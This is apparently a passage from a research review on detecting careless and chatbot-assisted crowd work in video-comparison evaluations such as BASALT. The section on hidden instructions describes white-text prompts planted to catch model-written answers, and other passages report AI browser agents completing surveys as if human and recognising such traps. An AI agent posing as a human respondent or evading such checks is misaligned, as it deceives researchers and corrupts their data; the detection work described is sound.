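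In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk, admitting only people in the United States with an approval rate above 98%. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (83.7%). The 95% intervals run from about 3% to 19% for Prolific and from 71% to 91% for MTurk. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the MTurk interval is probably too narrow, because 20 of the 49 participants had closely related internet addresses and may not have been 20 separate people. Xu and Malkin also had no independent record of who had used a model.

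The difference between platforms makes their other results harder to interpret. Across four versions of the survey, 41 of the 46 people they suspected of using a model came from MTurk, compared with 8 of the 153 they did not suspect. The suspected model users could therefore have taken longer simply because most of them were MTurk workers.

Kay (2025) gave workers 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". In over 96% of the pairs, MTurk workers who agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Neither attention checks nor a good reputation on the platform solved the problem. Now that MTurk has closed, this matters mainly to researchers who reuse data from its last years.

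*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure to Xu and Malkin's from a larger Prolific sample. About 9% of its 928 participants in mid-2025 submitted text that, judging by their keystrokes, they could not have typed.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found a much lower figure by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users, to the times of 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer in 1% of submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once. This is compatible with the 8–9%, which is a share of people in studies that asked for free text, while the 1% is a share of all submissions, many of which probably asked for none. The 1% also leaves out other chatbots, which three quarters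 of these workers used.

Of the 408 workers, 21 made 64% of the assisted submissions. In an evaluation like BASALT, where about ten people supplied at least a third of the judgements, whether one or two busy workers used assistance could matter more than the average rate across the platform.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model-written answers. This doesn't show what share of the answers were model-written. The figure may also be too high, because researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond, or too low, because some of the other 56 may never have looked. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in the survey.

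Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reply to Westwood* that software agents completing a whole study without a person are a separate problem. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents, estimates that agents produced 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on nine other platforms. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from older kinds of scripts, because language models did better than people on the same survey. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which outsiders cannot test.

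### Paste and keystroke logs

A script in the page can record every copy, paste and key press without storing what people type. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises logging only the pattern of input, to protect privacy.

A single paste is weak evidence that a worker didn't write the justification. In Xu and Malkin's study, 31% of participants copied or pasted something, but the researchers flagged only those who copied text from the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted to using a model. A BASALT form has only one open question, so under the second rule a single paste would get a worker flagged. Counting pastes across all of a worker's judgements would be fairer, since pasting into 28 of 30 justifications is unlikely to be an accident.

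Data Quality Hub, a website that compares survey platforms, uses a stricter test. It counts text as typed only if there was at least one key press, no paste, and no jump of more than 50 characters without matching keystrokes. The last condition catches text that someone drags into the box.

These logs miss workers who retype a chatbot's answer from another window. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people do this, because it saves no time in a survey. But it could save a lot of time in a video comparison, where retyping 300 characters takes about a minute and a half and watching two full-length house videos takes at least twelve minutes.

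Honest workers can also fail the check, because some draft in a word processor and some dictate, which can insert whole phrases without a key press. Nobody can give an exact error rate without a record of who used a model, but Veselovsky and colleagues provide some evidence. Their text classifier labelled 55% of summaries as model-written when the worker had copied text, against 9% when the worker had not. Copying was clearly related to model use, but almost half of the copiers' summaries were classified as human-written.

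Switching browser tabs is much weaker evidence. A rule based on frequent switching matched Xu and Malkin's main rules for 80% of participants, but clearing everybody would have matched them for 77%.

### Hidden instructions in the page

A researcher can also hide an instruction on the page in white text on a white background. Workers won't see it, but if they copy the whole page into a chatbot, the instruction will be copied too. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) used this method in a study unrelated to nuts. The hidden instruction was to include the word "hazelnut", and 16 participants (1.6%) did so in their answers.

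Few people would write "hazelnut" in a justification by chance, so its presence is strong evidence that the worker didn't write the justification themselves. The main exception is a blind worker whose screen reader reads the hidden instruction aloud, and who may reasonably follow it. Researchers should hide the instruction from screen readers too, or ask the worker before drawing a conclusion.

Passing the hidden-text test is very weak evidence that a worker wrote the justification. White text doesn't show up in a screenshot, and a worker who types a request to an AI in their own words doesn't pass on the hidden instruction. Some AI agents also recognise such traps. Rilla and colleagues found identical nonsense from several participants who had passed the hidden-text test, had not tried to paste, and had perfect scores on reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots.

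### Text classifiers

Classifiers estimate from the wording alone whether a model wrote a text. Most are designed for long passages, but the average BASALT justification has fewer than 40 words. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six classifiers on short answers. Some answers came from three surveys that predate modern chatbots, so they were certain to be human-written. Models wrote the rest.

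The classifiers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random model-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When a model wrote the whole answer, the best classifier for each survey reached 0.81–0.93. When the model only polished a person's answer, the best results were 0.64–0.74. When an agent imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey, the best classifiers averaged 0.61.

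A researcher has to pick a cut-off for flagging respondents. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of human respondents, the best classifiers caught 12% of the imitating agents. If 100 of 1,000 respondents were such agents, these classifiers would correctly flag 12 agents and wrongly flag 45 people.

Wang and colleagues did better by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. Their agents wrote answers of more even length than people did, seldom wrote very short ones, kept closer to the wording of the question and filled in more optional boxes. Combining these signs raised the share of agents caught from 12% to 28% at the same rate of false alarms. Applying the method unchanged to justifications with a minimum length would be risky, because it treats even length as a sign of a machine and would flag terse workers like Ana, who always stop just above the minimum.

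*An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) cautions that detector scores are only estimates of probability. Human readers can't be certain either. Most of the researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model-written answers recognised them by an AI-like style, but a careful worker with formal English can write that way, and so can one who used a model only to correct the grammar.

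### Questions only a viewer could answer

A researcher can set a task that requires watching a video instead of trying to determine who wrote the text. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. In one of its checks, respondents type four numbers that appear one after another in a short video. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that 98% of Prolific respondents passed, compared with 17% of agents in a test of 240 agent runs.

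The check is good, but the 2% of people who fail it matter when agents are rare. If agents make up 1% of 1,000 submissions, about eight agents and 20 people will fail. The 17% pass rate for agents also dates from early 2026, and newer models may well pass more often.

For BASALT, a researcher could overlay numbers on the videos at random moments, which is easy, or ask workers what happened in them. A question such as "Which animal did the left player find first?" tests attention to the game itself, and workers cannot answer it from the task description. Someone would have to write the questions, but there were only about 750 videos across the four tasks, and each question could be reused for every worker who saw that video.

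Questions about the video catch careless workers as well as chatbots that have no access to it. They can also fail a worker who saw one player make a fatal mistake, skipped the rest and voted correctly. The page can avoid this by showing a question about a part of the video that the worker played. Even then, people forget details, so one wrong answer is weak evidence.

### Identity checks

Identity checks look for people who control several accounts or who aren't who their accounts claim they are. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) estimates that between 33% and 56% of the MTurk accounts in two studies were probably "puppets", accounts run by someone who controlled several. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes researchers who found people buying and selling MTurk accounts on Facebook. When the researchers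 invited suspected bots to video interviews, they met people in other countries who spoke little English.

Common checks compare IP addresses, map coordinates and device fingerprints, which are combinations of settings that tend to be unique to one machine. These checks can wrongly flag couples who share a connection, students in the same hall of residence, and anyone whose mobile network gives many customers the same address. Data Quality Hub partly allows for this by accepting up to four responses from the same coordinates. Nobody seems to have published how often such rules wrongly flag different people.

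A worker can pass every identity check and still paste in a chatbot's text, and many of the 408 Prolific workers did. But pasted text and identity problems overlap. In the keystroke study of 928 participants, those who submitted text they could not have typed were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant.

### What preventive measures changed

The most thorough test of prevention dates from July 2023. Veselovsky and colleagues randomly divided 720 Prolific workers among nine versions of the summarising task. These combined three kinds of request with three levels of technical difficulty, and a classifier then estimated how many workers had used a model:

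| | No obstacle | Source text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked not to use a chatbot | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with an obstacle cut the estimate by about two fifths. Asking workers to use their own words had no clear effect. With some 80 workers in each cell, the estimates are uncertain by roughly four to seven percentage points either way, so small differences in the table mean little. The image obstacle is also less effective now that chatbots can read images.

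Among summaries classified as human-written, those by workers who had been asked directly not to use a model kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. The request may have discouraged people. It may also have removed some good model-written summaries that the classifier had missed, in which case the human work was no worse than before.

Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on MTurk. At least 27% still appeared to use a model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Seven people sent no keystroke data, possibly because they had switched off the script. The 27% can't be compared with the earlier 83.7%, because blocking paste also removed the main evidence of model use. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving paste enabled and logging it, because the answers got worse when they blocked it, though they suspect that using MTurk may be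 part of the reason.

They also asked 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI. The number flagged fell from four to none, which could easily be chance. Asking had a clearer effect on AI agents that operate a web browser. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but in none of 30 when the page asked for human answers. Perplexity's agent fell from 21 completions to 7. That evidence alone justifies including such a request, since it takes only a sentence.

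Selecting workers may reduce assistance more than changing the form, because a few workers account for most of it. Leaving out the 21 heaviest users would have cut Sehgal and colleagues' rate from 1% to 0.4%, but a researcher has to identify such people in advance. Celebi and colleagues propose recruiting widely for a short first study and inviting back only those who pass its checks. An evaluation like BASALT could use each worker's first few judgements as that first study.

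### Workers who only want help with the wording

A worker in Brazil might watch both pen videos, decide that the left player won because the other player's gate opened against a wall, type this in Portuguese, and then paste in a chatbot's English translation. The paste log will record this and a classifier may flag the text, but the judgement and the reason are the worker's own. Only the length and tone come from the chatbot, so a researcher should leave them out of any analysis of effort.

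In a survey of Prolific participants reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third had used models for open answers, most often because they needed help expressing their thoughts. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes help that shapes how a person arrives at a response from help that changes only its expression. Researchers disagree about what to allow. Of the 120 who gave Velutharambath and colleagues an opinion, 22 accepted polishing, six mentioned help for people writing in a second language, and 14 would never accept the use of a model.

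Workers can also delegate the judgement itself to a chatbot. About half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved a choice, a rating or some other fixed answer. When the task is to compare two chatbot responses, a worker can paste both into another chatbot and select the one it rates higher, without submitting any suspicious text.

Sehgal and colleagues had the workers' conversations with the model, so they could tell whether it had supplied some of what the study was meant to measure or had only corrected or translated a worker's own answer. They counted a submission as assisted only in the first case. Software sorted the submissions, and its labels matched a human coder's on 88 of 100. Xu and Malkin had no such conversations and treated the two kinds of help as impossible to tell apart.

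The finished text often doesn't show whether a worker used a chatbot for help with wording or to make the judgement, but a video comparison leaves other evidence. A worker who plays both videos, votes and only then leaves the page probably wanted help with wording. One who leaves before voting and votes on returning may have asked the chatbot for a verdict, though this isn't conclusive because the worker may have left to translate the instructions. A specific, true detail from the video, such as a gate against a wall, still counts in the worker's favour unless the chatbot had the video too. If doubt remains, the researcher can ask a short follow-up question about the video and accept an answer in any language.

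It would be easier to collect the evidence from the start. The form could ask for a few rough notes in the worker's own language, then offer an optional box for a polished version. The notes would show whether the worker had a reason before polishing the text, although a worker could fake them. The form should also say that translation and correction are allowed and ask what help the worker used. People are reluctant to admit to something that sounds like cheating. Of 31 workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues caught by their strictest rules, only 11 said they had used ChatGPT. More might answer honestly if "I used it to translate my reason" were one of the options.

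## Testing whether effort signals predict correct judgements

Nobody appears to have checked the BASALT workers' times and justifications against known answers. Researchers have run that check on other crowd tasks, but the two most direct tests are old, from 2011 and 2018. In both, researchers logged how MTurk workers behaved on the page, trained a model on the logs and measured how well it predicted the quality of the work. Behaviour predicted quality to some extent, though less well than the best-known figure from 2011 suggests.

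### Words, tags and reading in 2011

Rzeszotarski and Kittur trained their models on activity logs from their noun, image-tag and reading tasks. For the noun task they set the pay rather high, at five cents a list, to attract cheats. They probably succeeded, because workers classified only 83% of the words correctly on average, where a blank form would have scored 73%.

A list passed if at least 80% of its words were right. A decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that software learns from examples, sorted passes from fails with 83% accuracy. Always guessing "pass" would have been right 63% of the time, since 116 of the 185 lists passed.

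That is a large improvement, but the tree's inputs included how many clicks the worker had made and how many boxes they had used. Workers answered this form by ticking boxes, so a list with hardly any clicks was bound to miss most of the nouns. When Rzeszotarski and Kittur used only scrolling, mouse movement and the gap between MTurk's time and on-task time, accuracy fell to 78%.

Predicting the actual score was harder than predicting a pass or a fail:

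| Task | Submissions | Workers | Correlation of predicted with actual score | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick the nouns | 185 | 21 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Tag four images | 114 | 52 | 0.59 | 35% |
| Read and answer questions | 63 | 45 | 0.26 | 7% |

The image tags had no answer key, so the "actual score" is the average rating from two people who judged how much the worker had done and how well the tags described the images. Higher ratings were associated with more time, more clicks and more distinct characters, but with fewer keypresses. A worker who types "dog" twelve times, for example, presses many keys but uses few distinct characters. This is a reason to consider the variety of a justification's text as well as its length when estimating effort.

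The tagging result probably overstates how well the method works. Rzeszotarski and Kittur had asked about half of these workers to act as clever cheats so that quality would vary more, which makes it easier to predict. Among the 81 submissions that the raters found acceptable or better, the correlation was 0.46. The model also identified clear cheating with 93% accuracy, but only 17 of the 114 submissions were clear cheats, so labelling every submission "honest" would have been 85% accurate.

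Adding the worker's identity to the model's inputs raised the correlation for nouns from 0.33 to 0.89. The 185 lists came from only 21 people, and each worked to a fairly steady standard, so a model trained on a worker's other lists and their scores needed little other information. This is a good reason to score some of each worker's output, but it is not evidence about clicks or time. Even when the inputs left out identity, the model may have partly identified workers by their habits, because the same people appeared in the training and test data.

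One result suggests that behaviour carries over between tasks. A model trained on the reading task predicted scores on the noun task with a correlation of 0.49. Oddly, the model trained on the noun task itself did worse.

### Relevance judgements in 2018

*Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) reports a test closer to BASALT, because each judgement was either right or wrong. On MTurk, 106 workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, while a script logged their clicks, scrolling, typing, pasting and window switches. TREC's expert judges provided the right answers, and about 66% of the workers' 3,984 judgements were correct.

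The researchers trained their models on some workers and tested them on others, which is the situation of anyone who hires a new crowd:

| Method | Correctly predicted whether a judgement was right |
|---|---|
| Always guess "correct" | 65.6% |
| One decision tree, modelled on the 2011 method | 60.4% |
| Random forest, using totals and averages | 67.9% |
| Random forest, using the order of actions | 68.8% |

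The single decision tree did worse than the guess. A tree easily learns patterns that occur only in its training data, and a random forest reduces this problem by combining many trees (50 in this case). The best model used counts of short sequences of actions, such as a scroll followed by a click, and its accuracy was 3.2 percentage points higher than the guess's.

Goyal and colleagues also tested the models on workers who appeared in the training data. For these workers, past agreement with the experts predicted correctness slightly better than behaviour did (69.6% against 68.4%). Combining the two gave 70.3%, so the behaviour logs added less than one percentage point to what a researcher could learn from gold items.

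The logs looked more useful when Goyal and colleagues combined several workers' answers about the same page. Majority vote was right for 64.9% of pages. Weighting each vote by the model's estimate of how likely it was to be correct, and ignoring votes with very low estimates, raised this to 72.0%.

### How a weak predictor can still help

The two results are compatible because predicting "correct" or "wrong" depends only on whether the model's estimate is above or below 50%, whereas weighting also uses the differences between estimates on the same side of 50%.

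Suppose two workers disagree about a pair of videos, and the model puts the chance of being right at 75% for Ana and 55% for Ben. It predicts "correct" for both, just as someone who always guesses "correct" would. But only one of them can be right. If the estimates are sound and the workers err independently, the chance that it is Ana is

(0.75 × 0.45) / (0.75 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.25) = 71%.

Majority vote has no majority here and can only toss a coin.

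Such ties were common in Goyal and colleagues' data. Of the 2,294 pages, 656 had two judgements and 1,170 had only one, so weighting could not change the result for those 1,170. To produce the overall gain of 7.1 points, accuracy would have to rise by more than 14 points on the 1,124 pages with at least two judgements.

That effect is surprisingly large for so weak a predictor, and the test may have overstated it. The 72.0% is the best result from several cut-offs for ignoring votes. The researchers split the data by page for this test, so the model had already been trained on judgements from many of the workers. They do not explain how they settled ties in the majority vote. When they used the model to decide which pages needed another judgement, the gain was smaller, at 67.4% accuracy against 66.2%, with 9% fewer judgements. This smaller gain is a safer guide to what other researchers could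 expect.

A flag for careless judgements can look even worse as a predictor and still be worth having. Imagine 1,000 judgements, of which 150 are careless. A time limit flags 60% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones:

| | Careless | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 85 | 175 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 765 | 825 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

If careless judgements are right 50% of the time and careful ones 80%, then 755 of the 1,000 (75.5%) are right. After the researcher removes the flagged judgements, 642 of the remaining 825 (77.8%) are right. Removing every careless judgement and nothing else would give 80%, so this crude limit produces about half of the possible improvement.

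If a flag is read as a prediction that the judgement is wrong, and no flag as a prediction that it is correct, the predictions are right for 62 of the 175 flagged judgements and 642 of the others. The total is 70.4%, well below the 75.5% from always guessing "correct". The flag therefore fails the test that Goyal and colleagues applied to their models, even though removing the flagged judgements improves the data. Most of the flagged judgements are correct, because careless workers are often right by luck and nearly half of the flagged judgements are careful.

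Correlations mislead in the same way. In this example, the flag's correlation with wrong answers is only 0.12, but even a perfect detector of carelessness would reach just 0.25, because careful workers also make mistakes. A signal can therefore detect carelessness quite well and still correlate only weakly with correctness.

The example assumes that quick careful judgements are as accurate as slow ones. They may be more accurate, because careful workers are quickest on easy pairs. If the 85 careful judgements that the limit flags are right 90% of the time, and careful judgements overall are still right 80% of the time, accuracy after removal is 76.8%. More than 40% of the gain in accuracy then disappears.

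### When weights and clicks did not help

Weighting was less successful in the COVID-19 study of MTurk workers. In *The COVID-19 Infodemic*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) averaged ten workers' verdicts on each statement, giving some workers more weight than others. They based the weights first on political views, then on a three-question test of whether people stop to think before giving a tempting wrong answer. Neither method brought the averages noticeably closer to the fact-checkers' verdicts.

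The experiment did not use time, clicks or text, though it is sometimes given as a reason to doubt behavioural weights in general. The reflection test also failed to identify better workers. Workers with no correct answers on it put 14% of the statements in exactly the right category, compared with 15% for workers with three correct answers. A weight unrelated to accuracy cannot improve an average. The weights also ranged only from 0.5 to 1, and averaging ten verdicts per statement had already removed much of the random error.

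Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, tried the reflection test again on 180 political statements and found no improvement there either. They had more success with a random forest that used each worker's identity and ratings, the words of their web search and a description of the page they chose. It predicted the fact-checkers' verdict on a six-point scale with 56% accuracy, against 17% for random guessing. But ten workers judged each statement, and people who look up the same claim use similar search terms. The researchers do not say whether they kept all the judgements of a statement together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they did not, the model could have used the search terms to match test judgements to statements in the training data and reproduced those statements' verdicts.

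Forecasting allows a clearer test of whether signs of effort predict correctness, because forecasts can later be checked against what happened. In *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms*, Matsui, Ferrara and colleagues (2020) grouped 547 MTurk workers by the order and timing of their clicks. One group of 104 looked less diligent but forecast about as accurately as the others. These workers submitted an exact copy of the crowd's average forecast 3.6% of the time, compared with 2.5–2.8% in the other groups, and wrote slightly shorter explanations.

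Matsui and colleagues present the equal accuracy as a sign that their method detects behaviour rather than forecasting skill. It also means that excluding this group would not have improved accuracy. Copying the crowd is a lazy but effective way to forecast. BASALT workers had no crowd average to copy, so laziness would probably reduce accuracy more there.

### Newer studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 often record behaviour in more detail than older ones, but few compare it with right answers. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) is an exception. Its participants checked suggested annotations, some of which contained planted errors. They spent 55 seconds on average whether their answer was right or wrong. When spotting an error required a conceptual understanding of the annotation rules, only 31% of answers were right. Someone who has misunderstood a rule can apply it slowly and carefully, so measuring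 time will not reveal the mistake.

Most of the other new work tests effort signals against agreement. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging judgements made after abnormally fast reading, but they did not test whether removing them would improve the data. Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for long runs of the same label as a sign of inattention in their three Setswana annotators. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches. The longest runs became more common for two of the annotators from the fifth batch, which is also when agreement fell most.

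That is more promising than speed, which was unrelated to agreement in the same data, but the change is small. If the tweets came in random order, the mix of labels in the finished dataset would alone produce runs of about 1.6.

Runs of same-side answers are easier to interpret when the page places the two videos on the left and right at random, because the researcher can then calculate how often such runs would occur by chance. For a worker who never answers "draw", any particular ten judgements in a row have a 1 in 512 chance of all naming the same side. But over 300 judgements, a careful worker has about a one in four chance of at least one run of ten.

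*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) identified careless workers from their answers alone. Eight MTurk workers labelled the attitude to Brexit in each of several thousand Reddit posts. All workers needed at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate, but several prolific ones still labelled at random or by a fixed rule. The researchers blame customers who approve bad work for fear of bad reviews from workers. They scored each worker by how often they matched the majority of the other seven on each post, removed the worst and had others redo the work. Agreement rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in one affected batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in the other.

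Part of that rise is automatic, since removing people who disagree leaves people who agree. The score could also miss a careless worker who always clicked "neither", because most of the posts were neither for nor against Brexit and that answer would usually have matched the majority. Careful workers can also disagree with the majority. *Minority Reports* (2025), a study of image annotation, attributes disagreement to blurred or distant objects and differences in skill, as well as to long spells of work without rest.

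Another approach is to measure care before the task begins. Miyama, Nakamura and Yamanaka (2026), in *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments*, asked workers to hold a card against the screen and resize a picture to match it. Workers who were far off could not join the main experiment, which measured how quickly and accurately people point at targets. The stricter the limit on resizing error, the better the data fitted standard models of pointing. But both tasks depend on a steady hand and following instructions, so it is far from certain that similar screening would help as much when workers judge Minecraft houses.

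### Obvious pairs and harder gold items

Testing effort signals on judgements of AI agents requires some comparisons with known answers. BASALT's public videos readily supply these, because either of the two human experts should almost always beat the agent that acts at random. Pairing each expert with that agent in each of the roughly eleven worlds per task gives about 22 such comparisons for each task.

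Milani and colleagues recommend a related check, confirming that the random agent scores badly on every question except the one about causing harm. This can show that the crowd as a whole is paying attention, but not which workers are. The existing judgements are also of limited use for checking individual workers, because only 394 of them compare two of the six main players. If all 15 pairings were equally common, about 53 judgements would compare a human expert with the random agent, which is less than one per worker. The software that chose the pairs probably selected even fewer.

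A researcher who repeats the evaluation could add pairs with an obvious right answer. Suppose a careful worker gets 97% of them right and a careless one 50%. If each worker judges ten such pairs, a rule that fails anyone with three or more mistakes will catch about 95% of the careless workers and fail only 0.3% of the careful ones. These pairs are a much fairer test than gold items that a diligent newcomer finds difficult.

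The table uses the invented time limit from earlier to show what researchers can and cannot learn from obvious pairs. It keeps the same 15% of careless judgements and the same flags, and changes only how often careful workers are right. The last column gives roughly how many gold judgements a researcher would need for an 80% chance of detecting that flagged judgements are less accurate, at the usual 5% significance level.

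| Type of pair | Careful workers right | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal | Gold judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 97% | 90.0% | 93.6% | 220 |
| Ordinary | 80% | 75.5% | 77.8% | 680 |
| Close | 60% | 58.5% | 59.3% | 6,900 |

On obvious pairs, nearly all mistakes come from carelessness, so a signal that detects carelessness can be identified quickly. On close pairs, careful workers make nearly as many mistakes as careless ones, and removing the flagged judgements gains only 0.8 points. A researcher who validated the time limit on obvious pairs alone would expect a gain of 3.6 points on the close pairs too, which decide the middle of the ranking.

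Obvious pairs also fail to catch workers who watch only long enough to recognise a random agent, perhaps five seconds. Testing whether workers watch to the end requires gold items with a less visible fault. Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues (2026) made such items in *SLVMEval*, using videos that averaged 19 minutes. They damaged one copy of each video by lowering the contrast, removing scenes, putting scenes in the wrong order or replacing the background. They left the other copy intact, so they knew which version was better.

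Five crowd workers first checked whether each fault was visible, and the doubtful ones were discarded. Even so, workers who compared the intact and faulty versions chose the intact one in 84.7–96.8% of cases, depending on the fault. One mistake on a gold item of this kind is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and a researcher should run a pilot with trusted judges to learn how often careful people fail.

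The same method would suit the animal pen. Workers could compare an expert's full video with a copy that ends twenty seconds early, before the second animal enters the pen. They may notice that the videos begin identically and realise they are being tested. A less conspicuous test would have the expert play the same world twice and leave the gate open the second time.

### Running the comparison fairly

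Even with good gold items, the result depends on how the researcher divides the data. A few busy workers supplied much of the BASALT data, so a model trained on some of a worker's judgements and tested on the rest could do well just by learning which workers are reliable. Each worker's judgements should therefore all go into the training data or all go into the test data. The researcher should also choose the time limit or other cut-off before looking at the test data, and report the model's accuracy alongside the accuracy of always guessing "correct".

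With 100 gold judgements from ordinary pairs, a researcher would detect the time limit's effect only about one time in five. A null result from a test of that size is therefore very weak evidence that there is no effect, especially if the judgements come from only a few workers.

Expert review can supply answers for ordinary pairs, which have no built-in right answer. At least two experts should judge each pair separately, without seeing the worker's choice, time or justification, because an expert who knows a judgement took nine seconds will disagree with it more readily. Pairs on which the experts differ are better left out of the accuracy figures, though the researcher should report how many there were.

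The sample should include judgements that no signal has flagged. In the invented example, reviewers who checked only the 175 flagged judgements would find that about half were careless, but they would miss the 60 careless judgements among the other 825. A random sample of 100 unflagged judgements would contain about seven careless ones, enough to show that the time limit misses many.

### Asking the same question twice

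When there is no right answer, researchers can still test whether workers agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test for judgements of chatbot responses. Prolific participants compared two responses to a question of their own, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

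The researchers had screened the main judgements for failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour, removing 151 of 972, though they do not say whether they screened the repeats the same way. Participants also had a reason to care, because the responses answered their own questions. Carelessness therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the reversals. With only 75 comparisons from ten people, the true figure could easily be 60% or 75%, but either would be hard to reconcile with the idea that an attentive person has one fixed preference and always reports it.

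A little algebra gives an idea of what 68% implies. Suppose each person has a settled preference for every pair and reports it with probability *a* each time, independently. The two answers match if both report the preference or both miss it, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.68,

which gives *a* = 0.8. Under these assumptions, even someone who knew every participant's settled preferences would predict a single answer correctly only 80% of the time. A model of effort signals that falls short of 100% on data like these may have little left to find.

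Repeated pairs are also not very sensitive to carelessness. A careless worker who guesses between two agents will repeat the answer 50% of the time, and a careful one who is right 80% of the time will repeat it 68% of the time. Five repeated pairs per worker are too few to tell them apart. Pooling all the workers helps, but in the invented example the repeat rates would still be close, at 59% for flagged judgements and 67% for the rest. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,000 repeated judgements, three times as many as with gold items from ordinary pairs.

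The repeats are more informative if workers also state how strongly they prefer one side. Participants who had first called a response "much better" chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The sample is small, so the gap could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if many reversals come from nearly equal pairs. A worker who reverses on such a pair may still have made an effort, such as watching both videos twice.

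## Deciding what to do with judgements that look careless

Even good checks miss some careless judgements and flag some careful ones. How strict a researcher should be depends on how much careless answers harm a comparison of agents. They often do less harm than people fear, and mistakes that careful workers share can do more.

### Random answers shrink the gaps

Suppose workers answer at random in a share *e* of judgements and examine the videos in the rest. If agent A beats agent B in a share *p* of the careful judgements, its recorded win rate is

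(1 − e)p + e/2.

If A's true win rate is p = 0.90 and a share e = 0.15 of the answers are random, A appears to win 84% of the time. Its lead on the Elo scale drops from 382 points to 288. A still stays ahead, because random answers pull every win rate towards 50% but never past it. A researcher with a good estimate of e can reverse the calculation to recover the true win rate: (0.84 − 0.075) / 0.85 = 0.90.

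The main cost is money. Every win rate in this example is 15% closer to 50%, so the researcher must pay for about 38% more judgements (1 / 0.85²) to detect the same lead with the same confidence.

The ranking of agents is reliable only if each agent gets about the same share of random answers. Suppose A and C each play B, and careful workers would give A 70% of its matches and C 66%. If a careless worker judges many of A's matches, 30% of A's results might be random but only 5% of C's. The recorded win rates would then be 64.0% for A and 65.2% for C, which puts C ahead.

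Chance can also change the order of agents with similar scores. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and replaced 10% of them with random ones. They tracked three of the 64 models. One fell from 36th place to 41st, one rose from 39th to 34th, and the third stayed 21st. Random votes favour no model on average, so these moves probably happened because models in the middle of the ranking had similar scores and each model had few votes.

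### Errors that careful workers share

Errors in the same direction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a fifth of all judgements go to whichever agent moves faster, however badly it does the task. If the slower agent would win 60% of the other judgements, its recorded win rate is 0.8 × 0.60 = 48%, and the worse agent ranks first. Collecting more judgements only makes the researcher surer of the wrong order, and the researcher can't use effort signals to identify the faulty judgements.

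Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, looked for such errors in the labels Microsoft collects to evaluate Bing. In one experiment, 1,000 untrained judges compared two pages of search results that differed only in background colour, white on one and a hard-to-read neon green on the other. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced judges, who saw about 5,000 pairs in both orders, placing a page on the left increased preference for it by only about 2%, which is still enough to matter when comparing two similar agents.

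Position bias is the easiest of these errors to deal with. If the page puts each agent on the left half the time, a worker who always picks the left splits their votes evenly, as if answering at random, so a bias that workers share becomes random error. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI models that judge answers about long video, placed the intended answer at random and found that its human workers showed no preference for either side, but the AI judges did.

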